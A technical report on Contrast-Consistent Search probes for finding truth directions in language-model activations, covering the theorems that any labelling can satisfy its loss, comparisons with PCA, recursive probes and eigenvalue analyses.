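The confidence loss favours directions with high variance, while the consistency loss is low wherever the activations barely vary. Either loss can lead to a poor probe when used alone, as the example below shows. The table compares four possible directions in a hypothetical data set. For each direction, every pair has the positions shown in that row, or the same positions with both signs reversed. The comparison uses weight vectors of length 1, no bias and the symmetric confidence loss.

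| Direction | Positions of the two texts | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | CCS total | Squared difference, which PCA maximises | Relative inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost flat | 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.0025 | 1.8 |
| Close opposites | 3 and −2 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Wide, rougher opposites | 6 and −3 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 81 | 0.20 |
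| Wide, same side | 8 and 2 | 0.775 | 0.000 | 0.775 | 36 | 1.47 |

The consistency loss alone is lowest for the almost flat direction, and the confidence loss alone is lowest for the direction that places the texts at 8 and 2. Both directions put their two texts on the same side of zero, and minimizing the sum of the two losses selects neither.

### Relative consistency

CCS still has a bias towards high variance after the losses are combined. In the table, its total loss is lower for the texts at 6 and −3 than for those at 3 and −2, even though the latter are closer to being exact opposites for their size. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative consistency, meaning that the positions of the two texts nearly cancel compared with how far out they lie. One of their measures divides the squared sum of the positions by the sum of their squares:

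(a + b)² / (a² + b²)

A pair at exactly opposite positions scores 0, and a pair at identical positions scores 2. A pair at 3 and −2 scores 1/13, or about 0.08, and a pair at 6 and −3 scores 9/45, or 0.20. In practice, the score is the sum of the numerators over all pairs divided by the sum of the denominators.

Relative consistency is also closely related to PCA. For any two numbers, (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), so minimising the squared sum's share of the total variation is the same as maximising the squared difference's share. PCA instead maximises the squared difference itself.

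Schouten and Bloem find the best direction with an exact calculation, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. They also tried subtracting the variances instead of dividing them. Both versions almost exactly matched CCS where CCS was reliable. On a sentence-inference data set, where CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on its starting weights, the two versions scored 73% and 82%. So removing the bias towards high variance made the method steadier but did not raise its best accuracy.

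### Where CCS does better than PCA

PCA fails when something other than the contrast between the answers dominates the variation. Schouten and Bloem saw this when they moved from the answer word to the full stop after it. The methods performed equally well at the answer word on these three data sets, but at the full stop they differed enormously:

| Data set | CCS at the full stop (median) | Top principal component at the full stop |
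|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92 | 56 |
| Locations of cities | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 |

Truth was still easy to find with the labels. The second principal component classified cities with 97% accuracy and Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified number comparisons with 94%. The CCS objective found truth even though it wasn't the largest source of variation.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the experiment that removed one loss term at a time. Schouten and Bloem ran that experiment at the answer word, where the top principal component already scored between 87% and 100% on the same data sets, so the consistency loss could add little. It would probably matter more at the full stop, where choosing a direction by variance alone finds the wrong feature on some data sets.

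CCS also did better overall on some models. In the original experiments, it scored 77.6% on T0 and CRC-TPC scored 65.3%, but the published mean excludes T0 and so doesn't reflect this difference. Fry and colleagues found that CCS scored 83% on UnifiedQA's decoder and PCA scored 75%. On DeBERTa, however, PCA scored 86% and CCS scored 77%, largely because CCS scored exactly 50% on news topics.

Fry and colleagues also designed a loss that makes the trade-off adjustable. Their midpoint-displacement loss uses a weight vector of length 1 and a number λ between 0 and 1:

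L = λσ_m² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

Here σ_m² is the average squared sum of the two texts' positions, which is zero when the positions are exact opposites, and σ_d² is the average squared difference between them. When λ is 0, the method is essentially PCA on the differences. Higher values of λ put more weight on consistency.

The directions most similar to those of CCS came from λ values of at least 0.9 and had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with them. Consistency therefore strongly influences the direction CCS finds. This is compatible with the poor accuracy of the consistency loss alone, because an almost flat direction has a midpoint-displacement loss near zero. Even a small reward for displacement lets a direction with real opposites score better than an almost flat one.

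Greater similarity to CCS did not mean greater accuracy. Averaged over four sets of activations and five data sets, CCS scored 71.1%, PCA 73.1%, and the new loss 75.6% when Fry and colleagues chose λ for accuracy. That choice required labels, so 75.6% is not a fair score for an unsupervised method. The best λ was often close to 0, where the method resembles PCA, and often close to 1. Like Emmons, they conclude that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS and that its particular loss is not essential.

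### Results on newer models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, included CCS among 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false answers that sound plausible. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50. On question answering, the results were:

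| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 55.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 61.7 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

SAPLMA is a probe trained with labels, and perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model's own predictions. Perplexity needs neither labels nor activations, so CCS's 2022 advantage over model outputs did not carry over to this task. CCS did better on mathematics, scoring between 65 and 73.

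The task differs from the original one in ways that may hurt CCS. Li and colleagues had the models write their own answers, and by default averaged the activations over all the words of an answer instead of using only those at the last word. The differences between results at the answer word and at the full stop show how much such choices can matter. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well CCS detects hallucinations in practice than of whether the 2022 results hold on newer models.

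Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original method in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They built contrast pairs, subtracted the group means and read the last token, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They argue that the usual data sets make unsupervised methods look too good, because in those data sets truth is the most prominent feature, the right answers are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built data sets that each lack one of these properties, and all the existing methods they tested, including CCS and PCA, did significantly worse on them.

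An imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers does harm partly because subtracting the group means removes much of the information about truth. Suppose an activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and "no" is the right answer to a share f of the questions. After the subtraction, the activation's variance is 4f(1 − f), which is 1 when the answers are balanced but only about 0.04 when 99% of them are "no". Any other feature of the pairs that is still balanced is then much more likely to be the most prominent one. Canavan and colleagues use this 99% proportion in one of their training sets, where the questions are about whether computer commands are malicious and nearly all of the commands are safe.

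## The proof that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the objective

The case for CCS depends on a claim about its objective. Burns and colleagues expected that "few other features in a language model" would satisfy it as well as truth does. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that undermine this argument. They showed that for any way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", however absurd, some probe sorts them in exactly that way and has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible.

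### Theorem 1: every labelling has a probe with zero loss

A labelling is a rule h that gives each question q either a 1, for "yes", or a 0, for "no". It need not have anything to do with the right answers. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that outputs the label on the "Yes" text and its opposite on the "No" text:

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its induced classifier is h.

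The proof consists of putting these outputs into the formulas. The consistency loss is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = (h(q) + 1 − h(q) − 1)² = 0

The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output. Since h(q) is either 0 or 1, one of the two outputs is always 0, and so

min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

Both losses are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can do better. The induced classifier uses the average of the two estimates that the answer is "yes":

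½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q)

This average is above 0.5 exactly when h(q) is 1, which completes the proof. The symmetric confidence loss is also zero, because one output is 0.

Suppose h labels a question "yes" if it contains an even number of letters:

| Question | Letters | Output on the "Yes" text | Output on the "No" text | Induced answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
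| Are cats mammals? | 14 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 15 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 15 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Is Cairo in Spain? | 14 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |

In every row the outputs sum to one and the smaller output is 0, so the total loss is zero. The probe gets two of the four answers right, as expected from random guessing. A probe that detected truth perfectly would have different outputs in the last two rows, but its loss would also be zero.

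Each of N questions can have either label, so there are 2^N labellings, and all of them score the same on the objective. For these four questions there are 16, of which one is entirely right, one is entirely wrong and six get exactly two answers right. For 300 questions there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Fewer than one in a thousand of those are right on at least 60% of the questions, even if we reverse a labelling whenever that makes more of its answers right.

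A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, so its outputs can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Every labelling still has the same loss. If we replace every 1 in the table with 0.99 and every 0 with 0.01, each pair's outputs still sum to one and the loss is 0.0001 per pair.

### The exclusive-or

A letter count can pass a test of negation consistency, although a probe that simply detected an even number of letters in the question would fail it. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so the probe would give them the same output.

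The probe in Theorem 1 detects something else. It combines the letter count with the answer written at the end of the text, using the logical operation called exclusive-or, or XOR. The exclusive-or of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. Write n(x) = 1 if the text ends in "No" and n(x) = 0 if it ends in "Yes". The probe's output is then h(q) ⊕ n(x), where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or:

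| | Text ends in "Yes" | Text ends in "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of letters | 1 | 0 |
| Odd number of letters | 0 | 1 |

Any feature that both texts share fails the consistency test by itself, and passes it once combined with the answer word in this way.

The truth of a text is also an exclusive-or, with the right answer as h. A text is true if the right answer is "yes" and the text ends in "Yes", or if the right answer is "no" and the text ends in "No". If we replace the table's row labels with "Right answer is yes" and "Right answer is no", the entries show whether each text is true. The loss depends only on the two outputs, so it can't distinguish this h from the others.

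In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported that CCS sometimes finds a random word added to the end of both texts. A reader objected that a detector for the word "banana" would have a high loss, because either both texts in a pair contain the word or neither does. That is true of such a detector, but the reader missed the construction above. The trained probe had combined the word with the answer, and only its induced classifier tracked "banana".

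Subtracting the group means removes n(x) but not the combination h(q) ⊕ n(x), which varies within each group just as truth does. A normalisation that removed these combinations for every h would also remove truth.

### Theorem 2: the tie holds at every level of loss

Theorem 1 covers only perfect probes, and trained probes are not perfect. Theorem 2 shows that, for the symmetric version of the loss, probes that detect truth have no advantage even among those with a realistic loss of, say, 0.05 per pair. Given any probe p and any labelling g, there is another probe p′ with exactly the same loss as p whose induced classifier is g.

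The construction changes p only where necessary. On questions where the induced classifier of p already agrees with g, p′ has the same outputs as p. On the other questions, p′ replaces each output with its distance from 1, so that p⁺ becomes 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ becomes 1 − p⁻. Farquhar and colleagues write this as a single formula, using a version of exclusive-or that also works for numbers between 0 and 1:

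a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

When b is 0 this equals a, and when b is 1 it equals 1 − a. If f is the induced classifier of p, then f(q) ⊕ g(q) is 1 exactly where the two labellings disagree, so the new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

We only need to check the questions where the outputs change:

- **Consistency loss.** The sum of the outputs minus one was p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. It becomes (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1, which is the same number with the opposite sign, and squaring removes the sign.
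- **Symmetric confidence loss.** This is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement only reorders these four numbers.
- **Induced answer.** The average ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] becomes one minus its old value, so "yes" turns into "no" and vice versa. (An average of exactly 0.5 would stay where it is, a tie that the published proof ignores.)

For example, the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no" and leaves the total loss at 0.02.

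The theorem would not hold exactly with the original confidence loss, because that loss is biased downward. But the bias does not help to find truth. In this example it favours "no" over "yes", whatever the question, and it has no effect when the outputs sum to exactly one, as the consistency loss trains them to do.

Theorem 2 also means that a low loss alone is no evidence about which feature the best of several runs has found. If any probe reaches a given loss, then for every possible labelling there is a probe that produces that labelling with the same loss.

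### What the proofs leave open

Neither proof uses activations. The probes in the theorems can be any function of the text, including a lookup table with an output for each text. The linear probes that CCS uses are much more restricted. Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems show only that these arbitrary probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

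Without such restrictions, supervised learning has a similar problem, because many functions fit any given set of labelled examples perfectly and can differ on every other input. But the labels at least determine the answers to the training questions, whereas any answers to those questions can satisfy the CCS objective.

The restriction to linear probes is a real one, because a weighted sum cannot compute an exclusive-or from its two ingredients. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h and n, each equal to 0 or 1. A probe with weights u and v and bias b should have a positive sum when exactly one of them is 1, which requires

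u + b > 0 and v + b > 0

It should have a negative sum when both are 0 and when both are 1, which requires

b < 0 and u + v + b < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives u + v + 2b < 0, so no weights satisfy both.

A linear probe can therefore detect the exclusive-or of the letter count's parity and the answer word only if the activations make it linearly separable. The model may, for example, have already computed this combination and represented it along some direction. CCS can likewise find truth only if the model computes whether "Are cats mammals? No" is true, instead of merely representing the right answer and the word "No" separately. Computing truth has an obvious use in predicting text, since the truth of a statement affects what is likely to follow, but the parity of the letter count has no obvious use, let alone its exclusive-or with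 the answer.

Burns and colleagues made their claim about features "in a language model", so the theorems don't settle it. The theorems show that countless labellings satisfy the objective in the abstract, but the claim depends on how many of the corresponding directions exist in real activations. Still, Farquhar and colleagues argue in their forum post that the burden of proof lies with those who expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else, because nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect this. I think that is fair, since Burns and colleagues offered the consistency objective as the reason to expect the probe to find truth.

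### When a linear probe can fit any labelling

The other possibility doesn't require the model to compute anything special. If there are few pairs and many activations, a probe can use incidental differences between the texts to give each text almost any output. The argument that follows is this report's own.

Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the weighted sums that a linear probe computes for the two texts in a pair, before applying the sigmoid σ. The outputs sum to one when z⁻ = −z⁺, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). For a probe without a bias, as Schouten and Bloem point out, this means the probe's direction is perpendicular to the sum of the pair's two activation vectors. For a labelling h, we also want z⁺ to be well above zero where h is 1 and well below zero where h is 0.

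With N pairs, this gives 2N linear equations, one for each text, in d unknown weights. If the 2N activation vectors were linearly independent, meaning that none of them was a weighted sum of the others, the equations would have a solution for any target values. They are not independent, because subtracting the group means makes the vectors of the "Yes" texts add up to zero, and those of the "No" texts as well. The equations can therefore have a solution only if the target values also add up to zero within each group.

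Assume that these two are the only linear dependencies. Then 2N − 2 of the vectors are linearly independent, which requires 2N − 2 ≤ d, and a probe with no bias can produce any set of values that sums to zero within each group.

It remains to find suitable values. If h is 1 for m of the N questions, choose a large number c and ask for

z⁺ = c/m where h(q) = 1, and z⁺ = −c/(N − m) where h(q) = 0

with z⁻ = −z⁺ throughout. The values for the "Yes" texts add up to c − c = 0, and those for the "No" texts do too. The consistency loss is exactly zero, and the confidence loss approaches zero as c grows. The probe thus induces h with a loss as close to zero as we like.

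This works for every labelling except the two constant ones, for which m is 0 or N. No linear probe can induce those on centred training data, however many activations there are. To answer "yes" to every question, a probe would need a larger sum for the "Yes" text than for the "No" text in every pair, but after centring the two groups have the same average sum. Subtracting the group means therefore leaves 2^N − 2 of the 2^N labellings. For the four questions in the example, six independent activations are enough to reach 14 of the 16 labellings, including the one based on letter counts.

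The proof can apply to data sets and layers of realistic size. COPA, one of the data sets that Burns and colleagues used, has 500 questions about causes and effects, of which 60%, or 300, go into the training set. With one wording per question, this gives 300 pairs and 598 independent vectors. In a layer with 1,024 activations, for example, a linear probe could fit all 2^300 − 2 non-constant labellings, with 426 dimensions left over. A layer of this size would allow up to 513 pairs. If half the questions have each label, sums of 5 and −5 give a loss of about 0.00004 per pair.

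The guarantee no longer holds when there are thousands of pairs. Burns and colleagues normally train on all wordings of a data set together, which for most of their data sets means about 600 questions in nine wordings, or 5,400 pairs. They centre each wording separately, which removes 18 dimensions from the 10,800 activation vectors. To fit arbitrary values, a probe with 1,024 weights would have to satisfy 10,782 independent equations, which is impossible in general.

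Some labellings can achieve low loss even then, because the two sums in each pair need only be large and roughly opposite, rather than match exact values. A direction that represents a feature of the right form will meet this requirement for thousands of pairs as easily as for ten. More data therefore excludes labellings with no basis in the activations, such as a random one, but not those the model represents. A labelling based on someone's opinion about the question is much more likely to remain possible than one based on the letter count.

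Testing a probe on new questions provides a similar check. If a probe has fitted a random labelling to 300 pairs, nothing makes its outputs consistent on other pairs, so its loss there should be high. This test needs no labels, but it is not very informative in practice. Some of the mostly accurate probes that Roger examined also had a high loss on new questions, and a probe that had learned a well-represented opinion would pass.

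Even with few pairs, some of the available labellings are easier to find than others. Fitting a random labelling may require very large weights, since the probe has to magnify small differences between texts. Training starts from a weight vector of length 1 and stops after a fixed number of steps, which favours directions along which the activations already vary a lot.

### Inductive biases, for and against truth

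If the objective doesn't favour truth, CCS needs an inductive bias that does. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution to others that fit equally well. For CCS, this includes the linear form of the probe, the optimiser, the starting weights, the wording of the questions and the language model itself. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS rests on such biases, and that no robust argument ensures that these biases lead to the desired result. In the forum post, they write that the method's success "becomes an empirical claim about inductive biases".

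The natural reply is that the biases may favour truth. Most successful machine learning relies on biases that nobody can fully justify, because a large network could fit its training data in countless ways that would fail on new data. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) is optimistic partly because he thinks deep learning has special structure that alignment researchers can exploit.

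The original experiments provide some evidence for this view besides the accuracy of the top principal component. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on very small samples of 1, 2, 4 or more unlabelled pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size, and tested the probes on all wordings of the data set. CCS often did well with very few pairs, and sometimes with just one, although the results varied widely between data sets. A single pair hardly constrains the probe, because any direction that separates its two texts evenly satisfies the objective. If such a probe is then accurate on hundreds of other questions, the biases must have pointed towards truth.

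The experiment favoured CCS in one respect. For each model and data set, Burns and colleagues took the training pairs from the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which they needed labels to identify. With that wording, the model presumably separates right answers from wrong ones unusually clearly.

Schouten and Bloem suggest why the bias towards high variance would often help. Researchers write the two texts in a contrast pair to differ mainly in one feature, so that feature is often among the largest sources of variation, especially at the answer word. On this account, the bias favours whatever feature the pairs isolate, which is truth only if nothing else important changes with the answer.

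High variance is also a questionable sign that a feature matters to the model. Burns and colleagues note that one could stretch or shrink a direction in the activations without changing the model's behaviour, as long as later layers compensated. Two models could therefore give the same answers to every question even if truth had the highest variance of any feature in one and low variance in the other. Burns and colleagues raise this as a drawback of PCA, but it also applies to CCS to the extent that the confidence loss favours high variance.

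The comparison with ordinary machine learning is also limited. Engineers trust an image classifier's biases because they can test it on new labelled pictures. Nobody can do this for the questions CCS is meant for, and good results on easy questions don't show that the same biases favour truth on hard ones. Farquhar and colleagues say, slightly less confidently than they make the rest of their argument, that it is hard to put much faith in inductive biases for eliciting latent knowledge. They would be more optimistic if someone proposed an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gave a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The two theorems don't rule out such a loss, since they apply only to the CCS loss.

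### A parallel from unsupervised image models

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier one about disentangled representations. Pictures in a data set may differ in a few underlying factors, such as the position, size and colour of an object. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation. Researchers had proposed several methods for learning such representations from pictures alone.

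Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without inductive biases. Suppose that an object's position a and size b are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curves, and anyone who knows them can recover a and b. The same collection of pictures could therefore be described equally well as generated from u and v. A representation that separates position from size is completely entangled with respect to u and v, because changing either of them changes both position and size. Nothing in the pictures shows which description is right. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist whenever there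 are at least two independent factors, and not only for bell curves.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem is stronger than those about CCS in one way, because it applies to every method that sees only the pictures, while Farquhar and colleagues' theorems concern one loss function. But none of these proofs rules out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that suitable biases can exploit. The model needs a bias toward particular solutions, and the data must make those solutions the right ones.

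They then tested how well existing biases worked by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and a method's settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. CCS has the same difficulty when ten runs from different starting weights end with similar losses.

Locatello and colleagues also ask researchers to state any implicit supervision, meaning information about the desired answer that enters through an experiment's design. In CCS, much of it comes from the contrast pairs, which exclude most properties of the text before training begins. But every property of the question, combined by exclusive-or with the answer word, also differs between the two texts, so the pairs alone can't determine which of these combinations a probe will find.

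## How many directions in real activations pass the test

The theorems don't establish how many of the labellings that satisfy the CCS objective correspond to directions in a real model. When the CCS paper came out, Collin Burns hypothesised that a model consistently represents only a small number of "truth-like" features, such as whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true. The feature "Bill Gates would think this is true" could also satisfy negation consistency, but computing it would be of little use to a model unless the prompt mentions Bill Gates.

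If Burns is right, researchers could list the candidates by repeating a search like CCS, each time looking for a low-loss feature unrelated to the ones already found. One candidate would be the model's own belief, and picking it out would take little extra information. Three bits, meaning the answers to three yes-or-no questions, are enough to choose among eight candidates. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

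Robert Huben, an early commentator on the paper, doubted that the number would be so small. He argued that language models are good at role-play, so they may hold hundreds of truth-like features, one for each worldview they can imitate. These features would disagree in overlapping ways, most of them might be wrong, and they would be hard to tell apart with a method that has a 29% error rate. Huben acknowledged that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but he wanted an experiment to test this.

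Another reader pointed out that the number of passing directions could grow exponentially. Suppose a model has a separate activation for each group of facts. On a question about animals, the animal activation is 1 for the true text and −1 for the false one, and the other activations are 0. A probe with a large positive weight on every activation answers everything correctly. If we reverse the weight for animals, the probe gets every animal question wrong, but its outputs are as confident as before and still sum to one. With k groups there are 2^k such probes, all with the same loss, so with ten groups, choosing among them would take all ten of Burns's bits.

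### Untrained probes and the loss on new questions

Fabien Roger tested some of these expectations on UnifiedQA and GPT-J in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*. For each model, Roger kept only the data sets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and ran every experiment from 10 random starts.

Some of the probes had no training. For each one, Roger drew a random direction, used it to classify the contrast pairs and, as in the original paper, counted the more accurate of the two possible labellings. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy data sets.

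A simplified calculation shows what such a score means. Take the difference between the activations of the two texts in each pair. Suppose truth accounts for a share s of the total variation in these differences, and the rest is noise spread over many directions. The average accuracy of a random direction is then about

½ + arcsin(√s)/π

This gives an accuracy of 53% if truth accounts for 1% of the variation and 75% if it accounts for half. The 64% that Fry and colleagues found for random probes would correspond to a share of about 18%. A random probe's accuracy therefore measures how prominent truth is in a data set, and a method deserves credit only for accuracy above that level. Canavan and colleagues now include random probes as a standard baseline.

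Burns agreed that random probes were a better comparison than 50% accuracy, but disputed Roger's description of CCS's advantage as modest. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and data sets, since UnifiedQA's training on question answering probably makes truth unusually prominent in its activations.

On new questions, the trained probes' loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 that a constant guess gets. Roger found that the probes often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, but tended to be more confident about the correct text, so most answers were still right. A figure in the original paper made the probes look better because it showed training data. Burns acknowledged this and promised to make it clear.

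Burns thinks the difference between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, because researchers can always include the questions they care about in the training set. That is true, but it makes the training loss a poor guide. The figure used COPA. With one wording per question, COPA's training set is so small that a linear probe on the 1,024 activations of UnifiedQA's encoder can fit almost any labelling.

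### Twenty perpendicular directions

Roger then searched for more than one direction, following an idea of Nora Belrose's. The procedure, recursive CCS, fits one probe in the usual way, then a second with a direction perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. For UnifiedQA, with each probe trained on all the data sets together, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first step and declined only slightly over 20 steps.

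On data sets where CCS was accurate, runs from different starting weights found similar directions, often with a cosine similarity of 0.4 or more. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so CCS does not pick among these directions at random.

Roger concluded that at least 20 directions are candidates for the model's "beliefs", and that choosing among them would take more than a few bits of information. Combinations of the 20 directions are often good candidates too. If each direction can be included or left out, there are 2^20 combinations, or just over a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

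Burns replied that the paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He was interested in how many directions were functionally different. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many boundaries will separate them. Twenty directions that sort statements the same way would count as one for practical purposes.

Roger showed how this can happen with an example in reply to another reader. Suppose a layer has 20 activations that all equal 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Each activation alone classifies every text correctly, and the 20 axes are perpendicular, but the model represents only one feature.

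Measuring how often the probes agree could distinguish this case from one with 20 different features, which the accuracies can't do. If two probes are each right on 91% of the questions and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.91² + 0.09², or about 84%, of the questions. If they make the same errors, they agree on every question. Another test is to take a majority vote among the 20 probes, which would be right almost every time if their errors were unrelated but would stay near 91% if they shared the same errors. Roger published accuracies but did neither test.

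Even complete agreement on these data sets would not settle Burns's hypothesis. Roger selected questions that the models handle well, and on such questions "this is true" and "people would call this true" nearly always give the same label. The decisive test would compare the 20 labellings on questions where plausible features give different labels, such as those about common misconceptions. If the probes still agreed, they would represent one feature for practical purposes. If they split into groups, the number of groups would be a lower bound on the number of features.

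### Removing the difference of means

Roger also looked for a single direction containing all the information about truth that a linear probe can use. Roger used the labels to compute the difference between the mean activations of the true and false texts, then removed that direction from all the activations. Accuracy fell to about 50%, both for CCS and for probes trained with labels. Removing the direction that CCS had found barely changed accuracy, so CCS had not found the difference-of-means direction.

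In the example with 20 equal activations, the difference of means points along all 20 axes. Removing it sets every activation to zero, whereas removing one axis leaves 19 perfect classifiers. Burns took the result as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature. He suggested labelling the texts with CCS and then taking the difference of means between the two groups, which might find the better direction without ground-truth labels.

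I find this inference weak because the result follows largely from geometry. Removing the difference of means gives true and false texts the same average position along every direction, whether the original difference came from one feature or from ten that each correlate with truth. One reader of Roger's post simulated data with two informative dimensions, and a linear classifier also failed on that data after the same removal. Roger agreed that the effect isn't specific to neural networks, but pointed out that it isn't guaranteed. A few extreme points can shift a mean without affecting where most of the texts lie, so equal means don't always prevent accurate classification.

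### Does each kind of question have its own direction?

Later studies compared directions fitted with labels on different tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for questions about science, academic subjects and misconceptions are nearly perpendicular to one another in Qwen and Llama models, with cosine similarities below 0.16 in absolute value. It interprets them as separate notions of correctness. But Roger's 20 directions were exactly perpendicular and may all have sorted statements the same way, so a low similarity doesn't show that two directions represent different things.

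Evidence about how well a direction transfers is more informative. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that their performance varies with task difficulty. Roger's results give more support to a shared direction, because one CCS probe trained on all the data sets was about as accurate as separate probes for each. These findings are compatible, since Roger used only data sets that the models could already solve.

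*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a full linear probe with a single axis in small language models. The gap between them widens as the model fails to produce a larger share of the facts. A single direction may therefore work best on facts the model can produce reliably, which are also the facts people can most easily check.

Methods that place true and false at opposite ends of one axis face a further complication. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, averaged over 16 models, the directions of probes for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites. The directions from the probe that generalised better were less opposed than those from a weaker one.

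### Reading the eigenvalues

Recursive CCS can return many directions for one feature. Schouten and Bloem found a way of searching that avoids much of this duplication, by rewriting the search for relative consistency as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. As before, let a and b be the positions of a pair's two texts along a direction. The version they used for most of their analysis scores a direction by how much the variation grows when one text is subtracted from the other:

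(a − b)² − (a² + b²) = −2ab

The score is positive when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero. A pair at 3 and −2 contributes 12, and a pair at 8 and 2 contributes −32. This version still rewards spread, since a pair at 6 and −3 contributes 36, but a wide spread on the same side of zero now lowers a direction's score.

To add up the scores over all pairs, put the centred activations of the "Yes" texts in the rows of a matrix X₊ and those of the "No" texts in the rows of X₋. The total score of a direction w of length 1 is wᵀMw, where

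M = −(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)

An eigenvector of M is a direction w that M only scales or reverses, so that Mw = μw. The eigenvalue μ equals the direction's total score. A single calculation gives all the eigenvectors. The one with the largest eigenvalue has the highest total score of any direction, the next has the highest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

In the example with 20 equal activations, only one eigenvalue is nonzero. Its eigenvector combines all 20 axes and scores 40 per pair, while recursive CCS could return each axis separately. The list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, is therefore a better guide to the number of features than a count of accurate probes. However, it has the same limitation on easy questions, because two features that agree on every pair can also merge into one eigenvector.

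If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, but if several are of similar size, more than one feature changes between the two texts. On Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem found one clear peak for Amazon reviews, two for COPA, and a diffuse spectrum for a data set on inference between sentences. The spectrum was more diffuse on the data sets where the accuracy of CCS varied with its starting weights, which suggests that different runs found different features.

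A dataset can also contain several features by design. Schouten and Bloem used statements about which country a city is in, writing each with the right and the wrong country in both affirmed and negated form. The top direction separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without the negation, and the third tracked the negation itself. Each of these features is the exclusive-or of the other two, so models do represent some exclusive-ors along their own directions. This was the condition under which a linear probe could find the features in the theorems.

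### COPA: sentiment first, truth second

A COPA question gives a premise and two choices, and asks which choice is the more likely cause or effect. CCS did little better than chance on average, although its best run out of 30 reached 68% at the answer word. To find out what the top eigenvector represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions whose texts lay furthest out along it. In these examples, the text that picked the gloomier choice had a positive position and the text that picked the more pleasant one had a negative position:

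| Premise | Gloomier choice | Position | Other choice | Position | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.1 | I lit a candle. | −2.2 | gloomier |
| The shirt shrunk. | I poured bleach on it. | 1.7 | I put it in the dryer. | −2.2 | other |
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.2 | His guests were gracious. | −2.3 | other |
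| A man cut in front of me in the long line. | I confronted him. | 2.3 | I smiled at him. | −2.9 | gloomier |

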